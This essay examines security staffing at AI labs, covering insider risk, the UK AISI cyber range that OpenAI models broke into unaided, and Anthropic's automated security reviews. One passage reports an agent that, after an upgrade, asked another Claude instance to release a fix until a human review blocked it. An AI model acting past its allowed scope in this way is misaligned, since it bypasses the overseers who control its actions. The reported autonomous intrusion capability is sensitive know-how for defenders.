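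This was an insider-risk and physical-security problem. A recorder in a meeting room can pick up what researchers say about training methods. Preventing this takes careful vetting, control over who enters which rooms, and someone who notices when an employee is somewhere they have no reason to be. A former investigator may be better at this work than an excellent network engineer. None of the AI security courses spends more than a small part of its timetable on it.

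The incident is ambiguous evidence about staffing. Somebody planted a recorder in a room without a camera, but OpenAI said it had identified a suspect within days. OpenAI had been recruiting counter-intelligence staff quickly that year, and a larger team should find more devices. A lab with a better security team could therefore get worse publicity than a lab that had just as many hidden recorders but found none of them.

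### The Institute's network test

In the Cathedral case, AI agents did the searching. The strongest public evidence of how well models now do this comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. AISI spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated network for a fictional company doing sensitive commercial research. According to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would defeat it.

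On 1 December AISI announced that two OpenAI models had solved the Zero Energy cybersecurity simulation without human help. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) explains that the simulated network had strong security controls and no deliberately planted way in, unlike the one in its April 2026 test. Mathur reported in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it completed. An unrelated fault stopped GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run. An older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every time.

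GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). That amount would pay for little more than an hour of a security engineer's work at the lowest salary Anthropic advertises for the role.

Several conditions made the task easier than a real attack. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards. The network had automated protection on its machines, but no people or AI systems were watching for intruders and responding to them. A setup error also gave the models more initial internal access than AISI had intended, though they had no login details. The network was small and had no cloud services, so it didn't resemble a lab's. But AISI thought better software around the models, a larger budget or a human guide could have improved the results.

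The most important point for staffing is that AISI measured what a well-built network can withstand when nobody is defending it. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities* reports a warning from Peter Haigh, deputy technology chief at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), that the results were not evidence that a model could evade a capable security operations team. It is still unknown how many defenders such a network would need or how skilled they would have to be.

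The length of the runs shows why a lab can't staff security only during office hours. A median run that began at six in the evening would finish at about 9.25 the next morning. Keeping one person on watch at all times takes 168 hours a week, which is more than four full-time staff, or about five allowing for holidays and sick leave. RAND asks for qualified people at all hours even at its second-lowest security level.

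Haigh thought it possible, and perhaps likely, that the newest models could break into some British companies' networks unaided. Models whose weights anyone can download are four to six months behind the leading models, so he expected them to have similar abilities during 2027. Attackers could then run such a model themselves, where no lab could monitor its use.

### What Anthropic has automated

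Anthropic also uses models to defend itself. Jason Clinton's 2026 account of how the company secures its software describes which jobs Claude has taken over and which decisions people still make.

| Work | What Claude does | What people decide |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewing designs | Looks for likely weaknesses in each project and rates the risk | Whether to approve a project; teams may approve their own if Claude rates it low-risk |
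| Reviewing code | Several agents check each change, each looking for a narrow set of problems | Which code is too important to automate, and whether to accept changes to it |
| Investigating alarms | Reads logs, finds the cause, writes a report and sometimes a fix | Whether a fix is safe to release, with help from a separate agent |
| Checking the checkers | Records the reasons for each approval | Whether a sample of approvals was sound, and when to trust a new reviewer |

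Clinton wrote that the design-review tool had saved most of the application security team's time. Automated reviewers now make substantive comments on 54 percent of code changes, up from 16 percent. Clinton estimated that the current checks would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on Anthropic's chat service.

Automation has also given the security team new risks to manage. After one model upgrade, an agent investigating an incident messaged another copy of Claude, which could write code, and asked it to release a fix. A human review step stopped the release. Clinton concluded that a company should limit what agents can access instead of relying on the instructions it gives them. Anthropic now treats its agents as a new kind of insider threat and sends records of everything they do to the system its security staff monitor.

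Clinton was writing on a website that sells Claude and gave no staff numbers, so the time saved doesn't show that Anthropic needs fewer security people. The account also mostly covers software that Anthropic writes, whereas Cathedral came in through software it had bought. Reviewing code would not have found a recorder behind a television.

Even for code, whether people end up with less to do depends on simple arithmetic:

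*work left for people = growth in the work × share that models can't do*

Clinton doesn't say what share of review work agents handle. If review work had grown eightfold, in step with the code each Anthropic engineer ships, and agents handled 80 percent of it, people would have 1.6 times as much to do as before (8 × 20 percent). Agents would have to handle 87.5 percent to keep the human workload from growing. If they handled 95 percent, it would fall to 40 percent of the old level.

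### Relief or more work

One argument that the shortage will ease is that much security work is routine. Alex Hornberger, a technical director at the agency that runs the US military's networks, said in December 2026 that the government had tried to "people our way out of problems" by hiring more staff to read logs. MeriTalk's *DISA Official Urges Shift in Cyber Defense as AI Accelerates Threats* reports that he wanted to automate such tasks so that staff could concentrate on new threats, including zero-days. If this works at a lab, each specialist would spend more time on work only they can do, and the lab would need fewer specialists.

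In October 2025 Ollie Whitehouse, the NCSC's technology chief, said that AI would at first uncover more flaws than organisations had the capacity to sort through and deal with, but that everyone would eventually be much better off, according to The Independent's *AI will ‘pain whole swathe of UK economy before providing net benefit’*.

The first half of that forecast looks right so far. From January 2027, Anthropic will disclose serious flaws 30 days after reporting them to the software's makers, instead of 90, because different models increasingly find the same flaws. Help Net Security's *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs* (2026) notes that some serious flaws Anthropic has reported are already past the old 90-day deadline. Models can help write the repairs, but someone still has to check that each repair works and install it without breaking anything.

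Companies are also connecting AI to more of their equipment. Help Net Security's *AI has ended the assumption that an obscure OT device is a safe one* (2026) describes a 2026 SANS survey of industrial plants, in which 37 percent of organisations were using or piloting AI to run or improve their processes. Of the AI systems in operation, 26 percent could send data or commands back to control equipment, and respondents weren't sure whether another 26 percent could. Respondents named a lack of AI-specific skills or resources as one of the two biggest limits on using AI for defence. These plants will be looking for some of the same people as AI labs.

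AI should ease the security workload at labs sooner than at most employers, because labs have the best models before attackers can download anything comparable and can afford to run them constantly. But labs also attract the most capable attackers and have to guard against their own models. The mix of security staff will most likely change, with less time spent reading code and more on detection, suppliers and the permissions that agents hold. This evidence doesn't show whether a lab will need more people in total.

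Hiring data can't yet show whether this shift is happening, because CyberSN's count of American security job adverts ends in September 2026, the month OpenAI released Astra. Adverts for penetration testers fell and those for AI security engineers rose. Both changes fit such a shift, though tighter budgets could also explain the fall.

### Courses that finish after the job has changed

In February 2026 AISI estimated that the length of security tasks models can complete with 80 percent reliability had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Newer models have since exceeded that trend, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. If the length kept doubling only at that rate, it would multiply by about 1.8 during a four-month fellowship such as Heron's, and by about 14 during an 18-month programme like the one Clinton ran at Google. The estimate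 covers test tasks rather than whole jobs, but anyone planning an 18-month course has to guess what work will remain for its graduates.

If AI does most of the scarce specialists' work, a beginner who spends years learning to review code or read logs may qualify just as employers stop paying people for that work. Someone with ten years' experience who takes a week's course risks much less, because the course is short and the experience is useful in other jobs.

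If AI helps attackers more than defenders, graduates of long courses will find plenty of employers, but they will finish too late to help with the attacks that Haigh's forecast implies for 2027. The two readings differ mainly about the 2030s. A funder who expects the shortage to ease has little reason to train beginners now, while one who expects stronger attackers should start immediately.

If automation removes junior jobs, it also removes practice that future reviewers need. To judge whether Claude was right to approve a change, a reviewer has to recognise a dangerous one, and many people learned to do that by reviewing code as juniors. Courses could replace some of this practice by using the kind of test Anthropic's team runs on new AI reviewers, in which the team tries to slip malicious changes past them. Students could be given the same material with the AI's verdicts and asked which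 were wrong.

### Auditors need specialists too

New rules will add to demand whatever happens to the work inside labs. Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) reports that six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) have agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026. Illinois will require annual independent audits of large developers of advanced AI from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

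The claim that auditors and labs will compete for the same people is inferred rather than documented. Someone who can tell whether a lab's access controls would stop a skilled intruder could also build those controls. The need for independence also limits who can audit a lab, because a specialist who has just left Anthropic can't credibly audit it the following month. But lawyers, accountants and general risk staff could do much of the checking. The minimum standards for the six companies' internal controls aren't due until 31 January 2027, a month after the deadline for hiring auditors, so it is still uncertain how much security expertise the audits will require.

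The number of specialists needed could depend as much on when audits happen as on how many there are. Suppose each of the six audits needs four security specialists for three months. If all six happen at once, auditors need 24 specialists. If they are spread over the year, two teams of four could do them all. Twenty-four people would be too few to notice in national workforce figures, but they could be a large part of the supply in a narrow specialism.

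No course can train auditors by the end of December, so the first auditors will have to come from existing firms, government or the labs' pool of candidates. The Illinois deadline leaves at least a year, which is enough time for an experienced security professional to learn how labs work, but not for a beginner to become an experienced security professional.
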